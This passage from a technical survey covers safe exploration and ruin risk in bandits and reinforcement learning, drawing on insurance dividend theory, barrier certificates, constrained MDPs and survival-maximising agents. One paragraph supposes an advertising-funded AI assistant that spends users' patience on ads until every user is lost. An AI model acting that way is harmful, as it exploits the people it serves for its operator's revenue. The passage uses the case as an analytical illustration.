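This bound follows from combining Wu and colleagues' constraint with the line-crossing results of Howard and colleagues, though Wu and colleagues don't state it. For a default bet with a 60% chance of gain and α = 10%, r is 0.36. If a tolerated ruin probability of 0.1% is split equally between the two terms, the agent needs 22 units of capital, compared with 18 if it only makes the default bet. With the extra 4 units, the agent can try actions that lose on average, which the exponential gate forbids unless the agent has credit. The trials still have to wait for income, and if an untried action might lose a full unit every time, the agent needs to make 59 default bets before the first trial.

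*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) adds a starting reserve to the margin, so the agent can explore before it has earned anything. The paper also covers a default arm whose average reward is unknown. Suppose the default and a new action share the same unknown average, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent must keep 95% of the default's reward. Subtracting 95% of the default's best case from the new action's worst case gives 0.4 − 0.57 = −0.17, which counts against the new action. But because the two averages are equal, the new action exceeds the requirement by at least 5% of 0.4, or 0.02.

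In Cheng's simulations, estimating the difference directly reduced the share of rounds where the agent fell back on the default from 88% to 19%. Recalculating old charges as the estimates improved cut it to 0.5%. Insurers similarly release reserves when claims turn out smaller than they feared. When the agent had past data only on the default, direct estimation hardly helped, but recalculation still cut the share from 92% to 12%. The simulations assumed that rewards are linear and their odds never change.

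### Baselines when actions change the state

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a baseline is less dependable when actions have lasting effects. Exploration can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline policy earns little, and following the baseline then no longer rebuilds the margin.

The CUCRL2 algorithm plans in episodes. Before each episode, it finds the policy that looks best under optimistic assumptions, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from all previous policies and the new one. It follows the new policy only if this total would still satisfy the constraint. The estimate includes an allowance for the reward a policy can lose by starting in a bad state. The regret grows like √T, as it does without the constraint, but the agent may follow the baseline for on the order of √T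 steps, far more than a bandit agent needs.

In a test on a stock-control problem where the baseline earned 94% of the best possible average reward, CUCRL2 never breached the constraint during the period examined, while the unconstrained algorithm often did. But the theory assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which rules out unrecoverable states. It allows states that are hard to leave, but they weaken the guarantee because the bound on the number of steps spent on the baseline grows with the longest expected time any policy takes to get between two states.

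A surplus from earlier episodes doesn't help an agent that has to meet a standard in every episode. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) meets its constraints in every episode by mixing an exploratory policy with a safe one. If the safe policy has a weight of 90%, the agent runs it nine times on average before each exploratory episode. The mixture keeps the expected cost within the limit, but a single exploratory episode can still do more harm than the limit allows, and the safe episodes don't make up for that harm if it is permanent.

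### When there is no safe baseline

Riou and colleagues reject conservative bandits for their problem because they can't assume a safe arm. In a trial of two new medicines, for example, neither may be safe enough to serve as the default. If the default loses on average, μ₀ is negative and playing it shrinks the margin on average. The agent then can't recover from an unlucky trial, and in Cheng's scheme it has to stop when no action passes the test.

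Doing nothing is a safe default in some settings, but it earns nothing (μ₀ = 0), so the margin never grows. An agent without a starting reserve then can't try any action that might lose on average, while an agent with one has a budget that only successful trials can refill. A default with a good record may also carry a risk of a rare, large loss, in which case the agent will later need the income it has been counting as surplus.

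### De Finetti's dividend problem

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked what an insurer should do with its profits. If it never pays them out, its surplus can grow without limit, but its owners receive nothing. He proposed maximising the expected total of its dividends until ruin, with later dividends discounted. As *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) recounts, he proved that the best policy is a barrier when the surplus moves up or down by one unit at each step. The insurer keeps everything up to a level b and immediately pays out anything above it.

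Suppose the chance of a gain is 60% and a payment one step later is worth d times as much, where d is the discount factor. Let V(x) be the expected discounted payout from surplus x. Then

V(x) = d(0.6·V(x + 1) + 0.4·V(x − 1)) for x from 1 to b,

with V(0) = 0 because the process stops at ruin, and V(b + 1) = V(b) + 1 because the insurer pays out the extra unit. Solving these equations for each b gives the best barrier. The table shows the results for an insurer that starts with 3 units.

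| Discount factor | Best barrier | Expected discounted payout | Average number of steps to ruin | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 3.7 | 21 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 11.7 | 391 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 21 | 130 | 53,000 | 0% |
| No payouts | none | 0 | – | 70% |

Ruin is certain under any barrier because the barrier caps the surplus, so the chance that a run of losses will exhaust it never falls below a fixed level. With a barrier of 3, three losses in a row are always enough, and the chance of that in any three steps is 6.4%. An insurer that pays no dividends becomes safer as its surplus grows, so its total risk of ruin is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

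The insurer accepts ruin because discounting makes distant dividends almost worthless. At a discount factor of 0.95, the insurer would last 19 times as long with a barrier of 9, but the value of its payouts would fall from 3.7 to 1.5. The barrier rises slowly with patience. When the discount factor d is close to 1, making the insurer ten times as patient adds about 2·log(10)/r to the barrier, or 11 units here. Ruin remains certain at any discount factor below 1.

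Gerber extended the problem to the Cramér–Lundberg model in 1969. With exponential claims, a barrier is again the best policy. For some other claim distributions, the best policy has several bands, according to *On optimality of the barrier strategy for a general Levy risk process* (2011). An insurer following such a policy may pay out at a low surplus, save at a higher one and pay out again above that.

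### When discounted reward leads to ruin

Reinforcement learning agents commonly maximise discounted reward too. De Finetti's result applies to them if reward comes out of the stock that keeps them running. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example of an AI assistant, the capital is the user's patience. Suppose an operator adds advertisements to this assistant. Good answers build up patience, and each advertisement turns some of it into revenue. An assistant that maximises discounted revenue may show advertisements whenever patience exceeds a certain level, and eventually lose every user. A drone that spends battery charge on paid work faces a similar choice.

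The result doesn't apply to the survival bandit, where rewards stay in the agent's capital. The agent has no reason to withdraw them, since every gain counts as reward and makes ruin less likely. With 3 units and the same 60% bet, it has a 70% chance of surviving forever, even if it discounts future rewards heavily.

Discounting can also make a policy that is certain to end in ruin optimal, even when reward and capital are separate. In the delivery example of Baumann and colleagues, the robot doesn't use up its own safety to earn points. But if it values each trip at less than about 92% of the one before, the direct route through the crowd has the higher discounted total. The robot then takes that route every time, and someone is certain to destroy it eventually. The discount factor therefore needs checking wherever ruin is possible.

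### Penalties and constraints

An obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for ruin. In the one-unit example with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 100 raises the best barrier from 3 to 9, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 13. For an insurer that starts with 3 units, the average time to ruin rises from 21 steps to 391 with the smaller penalty and about 2,000 with the larger, but ruin is still certain. *De Finetti's control problem with Parisian ruin for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2019) reports that Loeffen and Renaud proved a barrier is also optimal in a much wider class of models when the penalty depends linearly on the deficit at ruin. Their condition is roughly that the chance of large claims falls no faster than exponentially.

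A designer can instead require the insurer to last for a minimum time. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) solves this problem with a multiplier, which works like extra income for every moment the insurer survives. A larger multiplier raises the barrier, so the designer can look for the multiplier whose barrier just meets the requirement. This again only delays ruin, so no barrier can meet the stronger requirement of a limit on the lifetime ruin probability.

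Limiting how fast the agent pays out can meet this requirement. If the insurer with 3 units pays out one gain in four, chosen at random, its surplus still grows on average and it has a 30% chance of surviving forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, its payouts are worth 7.3, compared with 11.7 under the best barrier.

The exponential gate gives a safe rate for withdrawing capital. With 50 units of capital and a tolerated ruin probability of 0.1%, each 60% bet earned a credit of 0.13. If the agent withdraws 0.13 units per bet, the danger score's expected value stays the same, so by the adaptive bound its lifetime ruin probability is at most 0.1%. It can therefore withdraw about two-thirds of its average gain of 0.2 indefinitely. It could spend the credit on trials instead, but credit spent on trials can't also be withdrawn.

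### Capital injection

Shareholders can also put money back in. In the model of Aubert and colleagues, where each claim raises the rate of later ones, shareholders receive dividends and may add capital at a cost of 1.8 per unit. They do best to wait until the surplus is below zero, because money added earlier might never be needed. Even then, they should pay only if the cost of returning the surplus to zero is less than the company's value at zero. In the baseline case, they should cover deficits of up to about 0.48, or 1.4 times the average claim, and let the company fail if the deficit is larger.

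In simulations of 100,000 insurers that started with one unit of surplus and a normal claim rate, 52% failed within 100 time units if they paid no dividends and received no capital. Under the policy that was best for shareholders, all of them failed, after 9.2 time units on average. When the claim rate rose far enough, that policy paid out the whole surplus at once, before claims could consume it. An agent with the same objective would use up its safety margin when the danger was greatest.

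Aubert and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one in which capital injections always prevent ruin. An operator who promises to refill an agent's budget can likewise keep the agent running, but only as long as the operator is willing to keep refilling it.

### Learning when to pay out

Aubert and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to find the best policy. A neural network took the claim rate as input and set two levels, one for dividends and one for capital injections. At nine starting points, the learned policy's value was within 3% of the value from a standard numerical solution. With three linked lines of business, where the standard method becomes impractical, the learned policy did slightly better than the best pair of fixed levels.

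The network learned from about 400,000 simulated insurers per training run, essentially all of which ended in ruin. Ruin does no harm in a simulator, but the simulator needs a model of the claims that is already accurate. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can solve the dividend problem, and that ruin is certain under the solution it finds.

Gao, Lv and He (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dividend Optimization in Partially Observed Regime-Switching Diffusion Model*, assume the insurer knows less. It doesn't know its average income or volatility, and can't see whether the market is in a good or bad period. They warn that the plug-in method can lead to much worse decisions here even when estimation errors are small. Their algorithm instead uses the surplus to update the probability of each type of period, and improves its payout policy by trial and error.

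They also cap the payout rate. If the cap is below the average income in both types of period, the surplus keeps growing on average and ruin isn't certain. But the algorithm explores by choosing payout rates at random, with some chance of a high rate at every level of surplus. An insurer that learned this way with real money would sometimes pay large dividends when close to ruin.

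## Replacing capital with a safety function over states

An insurer's surplus measures its distance from ruin, but most agents have no single number that does this. Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, offers a substitute in the form of a function V that gives every state a danger score. Engineers call V a barrier function, or a barrier certificate when they use it to prove that a system is safe.

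### The bound and its proof

V has to meet three conditions:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, its expected value after the next step is no higher than its present value, under the policy that the agent follows.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. The proof is the same as for the adaptive Lundberg bound, with V as the danger score. If the process stops when it first enters an unsafe state, V is a supermartingale. It is never negative and is at least 1 on every path that enters an unsafe state, so Ville's inequality gives the bound.

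Lundberg's bound is the special case in which the state is the surplus U, the unsafe states are those with U at zero or below, and V = exp(−rU). The third condition then becomes E[exp(−rX)] ≤ 1, and the bound for a starting surplus of B is exp(−rB). Gerber's utility argument for insurers was already more general than Lundberg's, but its function still depended only on the surplus.

### A robot beside a drop

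Suppose that at each step a robot moves one unit away from a drop with probability 0.8 and slips one unit towards it with probability 0.2. At d units from the drop, V = (0.2/0.8)^d = (1/4)^d meets all three conditions, and its average stays constant. From three units away, the lifetime risk of a fall is 1/64, or 1.6%. If the true chance of a slip is 0.3, the right function is (3/7)^d and the risk is 7.9%, about five times as high. Fifty practice steps might not reveal the difference, because a robot with a slip chance of 0.3 has about an 8% chance of slipping ten times or fewer.

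The last column of the table is for a robot that slips 20% of the time, except one step from the drop, where loose ground raises the chance to 50%.

| Steps from the drop | 20% slips | 30% slips | 20% slips, but 50% at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The adaptive Lundberg bound gives no useful limit on risk for the robot with loose ground at the edge. The last step before the drop has no average gain, so it fails the condition E[exp(−rX)] ≤ 1 at every r > 0. A function over states still bounds the chance of a fall at 3.6% from three steps away, because it can rate that one position as more dangerous than a function of distance alone would.

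A designer can check the third condition for each action separately, which turns V into a gate like the exponential one. Suppose the robot slips 20% of the time, V = (1/4)^d, and the robot is three steps from the drop. A new jump would land it either one step or four steps from the drop. The jump passes if the chance of landing one step away is at most 4.8%. The robot may try such actions in any order and as often as they pass, and its lifetime risk is still at most 1.6%.

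If the designer knows only that the slip chance lies between 0.2 and 0.3, V must satisfy the condition for the worst value in that range. The function (3/7)^d does, so the limit of 7.9% holds even if the slip chance changes at every step. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, study this kind of uncertainty, in which chance decides part of each step and an imagined adversary decides the rest. Their example is a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand that can take any value in a known range.

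Their main theorem covers concave functions, for which it is enough to replace each random input with its average. This shortcut doesn't work for Lundberg's exponential, exp(−rd), which is convex. The robot moves 0.6 steps away from the drop on average, so if the average replaced the random step, exp(−rd) would pass for every positive r. The designer could then make the calculated risk as small as they liked by choosing a large enough r.

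A valid V can also greatly overstate the risk. The smallest valid V equals the exact lifetime risk, but V = 1 everywhere also meets all three conditions and shows only that the risk is at most 100%. In one of Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan's numerical examples, a system is unsafe once a certain coordinate reaches 3, and it starts with that coordinate at 1 or less. A linear V gives an upper bound of one third on the risk. The true risk is zero, because the coordinate falls at every step until it is below zero and never climbs back to 3.

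### Bounds that worsen with time

The robot can keep moving further from the drop, just as an insurer's surplus can grow without limit. Many other machines have to stay inside a confined region, such as a lane. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) points out that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a large enough shock will eventually push such a machine out of its region. No V that starts below 1 can then satisfy the third condition, just as no amount of capital prevents the ruin of an insurer that pays out everything above a barrier.

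*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an extreme example. A system has to stay between −1 and 1, and the controller can return it to zero before each disturbance. If the disturbances follow a standard normal distribution, the chance of failure is still about 32% at each step and about 98% within ten steps.

Engineers therefore often limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, K. If they let V rise by up to c per step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within K steps is at most the starting value of V plus cK. This bound also gives an exploration budget. If the robot starts with V at 1.6% and its designer tolerates a 5% risk, it can take about 340 exploratory steps that each raise V by 0.01 percentage points on average. Ordinary steps use none of this budget.

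Controllers commonly use a function h that is positive in safe states, such as the distance to an obstacle. If h never exceeds a maximum M and doesn't fall on average, then V = 1 − h/M meets the three conditions. A robot that starts at 80% of the maximum then has at most a 20% risk of leaving the safe states. Many controllers let h shrink by a fixed fraction per step, which weakens this bound. If h shrinks by 1% per step, the bound for this robot rises to 71% after 100 steps.

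Freedman's inequality gives a tighter bound over short runs by using the size of the disturbances. It doesn't require a maximum for h. Instead, the designer has to know that no step leaves h more than D below its expected value, and that the variance of each step is at most s². If h doesn't fall on average, the chance of failure within K steps is at most

(b/(a + b))^(a + b) · exp(a), where a = h(start)/D and b = Ks²/D².

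Suppose a robot starts 8 metres from an obstacle and can never be more than 10 metres away. Its steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and none falls more than 1 metre short of the controller's prediction.

| Steps | Bound from Ville's inequality | Bound from Freedman's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 20% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 47% |

The proof of Freedman's inequality uses an exponential score like Lundberg's, but scales it down as variance accumulates. This correction makes the bound valid without an average gain, but also makes it worsen with time.

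Cosner, Culbertson and Ames tested the bound on a simple system with three kinds of disturbance, for up to 400 steps. The bound was higher than the failure rates in 1,000 simulated runs, as it should be, but much less cautious than a method that assumes the worst disturbance every time. They also simulated a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle. The robot's distance from the obstacle has no upper limit, so the version based on Ville's inequality does not apply.

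### Finding and checking a safety function

When a system has few states and known transition probabilities, dynamic programming finds the smallest V exactly. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) describes the procedure. It assigns 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to the rest, then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the expected value of the next state. After T rounds, each value is the chance of failure within T steps. For the robot three steps from the drop, this chance is 0.8% after three rounds, 1.2% after five and 1.4% after seven, rising towards the lifetime risk of 1.6%. A designer who stops early and treats the result as a lifetime bound will therefore underestimate the risk.

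This method becomes impractical with many state variables. With six variables that take 100 values each, the table has a trillion entries. A designer can instead look for a simple function that lies above the exact answer. One common approach restricts V to polynomials and has a computer choose the coefficients so that each condition becomes a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 1.5 equals (x − 1)² + 0.5, so it can't be negative for any x. This proves that the conditions hold, but the calculation also scales badly with the number of variables. Chen and colleagues show that earlier conditions were stricter than necessary in unsafe states, and that relaxing them there gives tighter bounds.

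A neural network can represent more complicated functions. Training adjusts the network to reduce violations of the three conditions at sampled states. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses such functions in reinforcement learning, with the aim of avoiding safety violations during training. But a network that meets the conditions at every sampled state may fail between them. A designer who knows a limit on how fast the function changes can rule this out by testing a fine grid. If the third condition holds with a margin of 0.01 at every grid point, and that margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, points 0.01 apart are enough. This requires about 100 tests per unit of length for one variable, and about a trillion per unit of volume for six.

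All these checks use a model of how the system moves. If the model has the wrong slip probability, the proof holds for the model but may not hold for the real robot.

### Limits on cost and limits on ruin

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost is at most some limit d.

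Policies that meet such a limit can have different probabilities of ruin. Suppose an agent has 5 units of capital and the limit d is 1 unit. One policy always loses 1 unit. Another loses nothing 90% of the time and 10 units otherwise. Both lose 1 unit on average and so meet the limit, but the second ruins the agent 10% of the time. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) make the related objection that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run, while a car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment.

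The two kinds of limit agree if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering an unrecoverable state and 0 to everything else, because the expected cost is then the chance of ruin. However, the limit usually applies to each episode separately, so the risk builds up over many episodes, as it does when an operator keeps restarting an agent with fresh capital.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining cost budget part of the state, which resembles tracking an insurer's surplus. Each cost reduces the budget when outcomes are certain, but when they are random, the budget moves with the expected future cost of the state the agent reaches. Suppose an action costs nothing immediately but leads, with equal probability, to a state with an expected future cost of 2 or to one with none. An agent with a budget of 1 can take this action, and without discounting, its budget becomes 2 in the first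 state or 0 in the second. Bad luck therefore raises the budget, whereas it lowers an insurer's surplus. The method keeps the average cost within the limit but doesn't prevent a run of losses.

### A permitted number of damaging events

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) replaces the average with a fixed limit on the number of damaging events in a run. The agent must choose actions that keep it within this limit with probability one. The helicopter owner's allowance of five crashes is an example of such a limit.

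The agent has to remember how much of the allowance is left. In one example, moving left brings both reward and damage, while moving right ends the run safely. With an allowance of three, the best policy goes left three times and then right. A policy that depends only on the agent's position can't do this, so the only safe policy of this kind always goes right.

For each action, Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest allowance that makes it safe. They take the worst outcome that could follow, add one if damage could occur on the way, and assume the agent then chooses the action that needs the smallest allowance. They start with zero for every action and repeat this calculation until the numbers stop changing. Suppose a robot has to cross two patches of gravel, each of which might damage it once. It needs an allowance of two, or one if there is a safe way round the second patch.

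The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the agent doesn't need to know their probabilities. This also makes the calculation extremely strict. The robot beside the drop could always slip enough times in a row to fall, so with an allowance of zero, every distance counts as unsafe, even one where the lifetime risk of falling is one in a billion.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows which outcomes are possible. The agent receives only a signal when damage happens. In the bandit version, it discards an arm the first time that arm causes damage, so it never discards a harmless arm and each harmful arm causes damage exactly once. An arm that causes damage 1% of the time lasts 100 trials on average before the agent discards it.

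If the designer tolerates some damage, the agent needs more evidence before it rejects an arm. Suppose it has to reject arms that cause damage more than 10% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an arm that causes damage 5% of the time or less. Testing an arm to this standard takes up to about 146 trials on average, so an arm just over the 10% limit could cause about 15 damaging events before the agent rejects it.

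With several states, the agent also has to trace damage back to earlier actions. Castellano and colleagues limit the average number of samples needed to find every unsafe combination of state and action to

(L + 1) · (n/ρ) · log(n + 1),

where n is the number of combinations, ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and L is the longest delay before damage can appear. For 25 states with four actions each, ρ = 5% and L = 3, this is about 37,000 samples. They call the bound loose, and it assumes that the agent can sample any combination it likes, which in practice requires a simulator. They also say plainly that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events while it learns. If the first such event is unrecoverable, the agent will never use what it has learned from it.

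### Safety across many plausible models

An agent that starts with a rough model can do better. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that draws many plausible versions of the environment and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. Each episode has four steps:

1. Adjust the sampled models so that they agree with the data collected so far.
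2. Consider only policies whose expected cost is below the limit, with a margin to spare, in every sampled model.
3. Among these, keep the policies that would visit states uncertain enough to be informative, and choose the one with the highest expected reward under the average model.
4. Run it for one episode and add the results to the data.

When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends and the agent uses the best safe policy it has found. With high probability, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The final policy is also close to the best policy that the agent can reach through a chain of safe ones. The agent may never find a better policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

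The guarantee requires the designer to supply an initial model, a limit on how wrong it can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit. The random disturbances must also follow a normal distribution. The proof can require a very large number of sampled models. For example, with three state variables, an error limit of 3 in the paper's units, and a 1% chance that no sample is close to the truth, the formula gives at least 3.4 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

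They tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five runs each. The algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. That version has the same flaw as the plug-in rule for insurers.

They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second on 45 measurements, and the limit applied to the energy lost in collisions. The car first learned a policy from recorded drives. In three runs, it then improved on that policy while staying within the limit, and a version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The car used neural networks in place of the models in the proof, so the proof does not guarantee these results.

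Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the expected cost per episode, not the chance of ruin over the agent's lifetime. Each episode also needs a fresh start, which is impossible for an agent in an unrecoverable state. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that a fresh start often requires someone to reset the machine by hand.

### Learning to maximise survival

Lin and colleagues make survival the objective. For a fixed policy, the chance of staying in the safe states for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1. The algorithm searches for the policy with the largest Λ, using the same kind of exponential average as the exponential premium.

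One approach splits each decision between two controllers. A regular controller picks the action that does the task efficiently, while an emergency controller picks a protective mode, assuming the regular controller will take the most dangerous action available. The emergency controller learns faster, so the regular one adapts to it. The designer must specify which states are safe. The odds of each outcome can be unknown, but some emergency policy must be able to keep the agent safe whatever the regular controller does.

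In the first test, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with three hazards between the start and the goal. The emergency controller chooses between two modes. Under "Normal", the agent moves in the intended direction 70% of the time. Under "Shield", this falls to 60%, but the agent stays in place whenever it would enter a hazard. The second test uses a simulated car with eight hazards in its way, which Lin and colleagues simplified to 169 safe states and one unsafe state.

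Lin and colleagues trained each method 100 times, for 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 with the car. The learned policies then had up to 60 decisions to reach the goal. Their method had a violation probability of exactly zero in both tests. Two earlier methods had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often, even though they could use the same two modes.

The result shows that the algorithm learns to use a safe mode when it has one. Shield already blocks every move into a hazard, so the algorithm didn't have to develop a safe mode itself. The car test also falls outside the theory, which assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other.

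The zero applies only to the finished policies, which Lin and colleagues tested with exploration switched off. During training, the emergency controller picked a mode at random 10% of the time. On the grid, these random picks alone led to about 7,500 steps in Normal mode, and any of those steps taken next to a hazard could have ended in the hazard.

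## Steps that no amount of capital can absorb

A large surplus doesn't help when a single action can destroy the agent, as a trip through the crowd can destroy the delivery robot. Lundberg's bound also gives no limit on the probability of ruin if destruction counts as an unlimited loss. The designer's only option is to limit the chance of disaster directly.

### A budget of probability

Let pₜ be the chance of disaster at step t, given that the agent has survived until then. Its chance of surviving N steps is

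(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

This product is at least 1 minus the sum of the chances, and at most exp(−sum). A sum of at most δ therefore keeps the lifetime risk within δ, while a sum above log(1/(1 − δ)) pushes it above δ. For δ = 0.1%, the two limits are 0.1% and 0.10005%, so the designer in effect has a fixed total probability to divide among the steps. An agent that reacts to what it sees also stays within δ if the chances add up to at most δ on every path it could take.

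| Risk at step t | Survival to step 100 | To step 10,000 | To step 1,000,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 1/t, from step 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1/t², from step 2 | 50.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the risk of ruin at step t is 1/t, starting from step 2, the chance of surviving to step N is exactly 1/N. The risks shrink, but their sum grows without limit. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and the chance of survival is (N + 1)/(2N), which never falls below one half. Smaller risks on a similar schedule can keep the total chance of ruin below any chosen limit. For example, risks of δ/(t(t + 1)), starting from step 1, add up to δ, so the total chance of ruin is at most δ. With δ = 0.1%, the agent can take a risk of 1 in 2,000 at the first step, about 1 in 10 million at step 100 and about 1 in a billion at step 1,000.

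An agent that also faces ordinary losses can divide δ between those losses and disasters. If it makes one-unit bets with a 60% chance of gain and reserves half of its 0.1% for disasters, the capital rule requires 19 units instead of 18. The 0.05% reserved for disasters covers five steps with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, and winning more bets doesn't raise that limit.

An insurer can also be ruined in one step, since a single claim can exceed its capital, but this becomes less likely as its surplus grows. In the earlier example with Pareto claims, an insurer with 440 units has a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million that the next claim exceeds its capital. After about 2,200 claims, its surplus has doubled on average, and the chance is about 1 in 8 million. If the surplus grows by g per claim, the probabilities that a claim exceeds g, 2g, 3g and so on add up to at most the average claim divided by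 g. The one-step risks therefore have a finite sum for any insurer with a positive loading and a finite average claim, even when claims are heavy-tailed, and more starting capital makes that sum smaller.

The robot's points give it no such protection unless it can spend them on something that makes the crowd less dangerous, such as a stronger body. Even then, it can avoid destruction only if the risk falls fast enough. If the robot's savings grow steadily with time t and doubling them only halves the risk, the risk falls as 1/t and someone still destroys the robot eventually.

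### Learners that keep trying everything

Many learning algorithms never completely stop exploring, because an action that looks bad may only have been unlucky. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploratory action has a 1% chance of destroying it. The risk at step t is then 0.01/t, and these risks sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. It has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps.

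*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, contains a much more general result. The agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the environment never resets. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the highest it could expect from its current position shrinks to zero with probability one. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, as it can with the definitions of regret that hide permanent damage.

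The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, "inaccessible" means that the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to take some fixed chance of destroying itself. They call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of self-destruction without losing most of its other abilities.

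The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only nine times in its whole life.
2. In another possible environment, everything looks the same until the tenth attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent must approach the best possible reward in that environment too, but it never makes the tenth attempt. This contradicts the definition.
4. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often, including any that carries a fixed chance of destruction, so it can't survive forever.

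A similar result holds for agents that approach the best reward only on average over time. Neither theorem gives the time until destruction. Both also assume an extreme standard, since few designers need an agent that would do well in a world where the tenth jump off a roof leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should stop requiring agents to meet this standard.

An agent that maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs can stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying that action at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give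 a reward, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. Stopping now has the higher expected value, although the agent will miss the reward if it becomes available at step 200.

### Exploring only where return is possible

An agent can also keep exploring but avoid moves it can't undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define a safe plan for an agent that is unsure how its environment works. A plan is safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return plan would bring it home with at least a chosen probability.

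They show why simpler definitions fail. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because an action may be acceptable once but ruinous if the agent keeps repeating it. Having a way back in every plausible model of the environment isn't enough either. If the exit is on the left in one model and on the right in another, the agent may choose the wrong one. Averaging the models can hide the danger. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually. In reality the agent has a 50% chance of staying inside forever.

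Deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that a computer can handle. The test uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. Any plan that passes is safe by the original definition, though the test may reject some safe plans. It worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

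The algorithm replans after every step and treats the agent's current position as its new home. A 99% chance of return under each plan therefore doesn't limit the lifetime risk to 1%. If 100 plans in a row each carried an independent 1% risk of no return, the agent would have a 63% chance of getting stuck. To control the lifetime risk, the designer has to make all the plans share one risk budget or require a guaranteed way back, as in the earlier grid example.

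*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies two tests to each new state. The agent must be able to reach it in one step from the states it already considers safe, and to return to them without passing through an unsafe state. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the same tests for agents such as a Mars rover, where the safe ground isn't known in advance. The rover takes noisy measurements as it moves and assumes that safety changes by at most L per metre. If L is 2 and the rover is confident that a spot exceeds the safety threshold by 10, it can treat everything within 5 metres as safe.

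With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state over its whole lifetime. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one. But the agent must start in a safe area and know both L and where each move leads. If L is really 4, ground 5 metres from the spot could be 10 below the threshold. A sudden cliff would violate the assumption entirely.

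### What survival can't show

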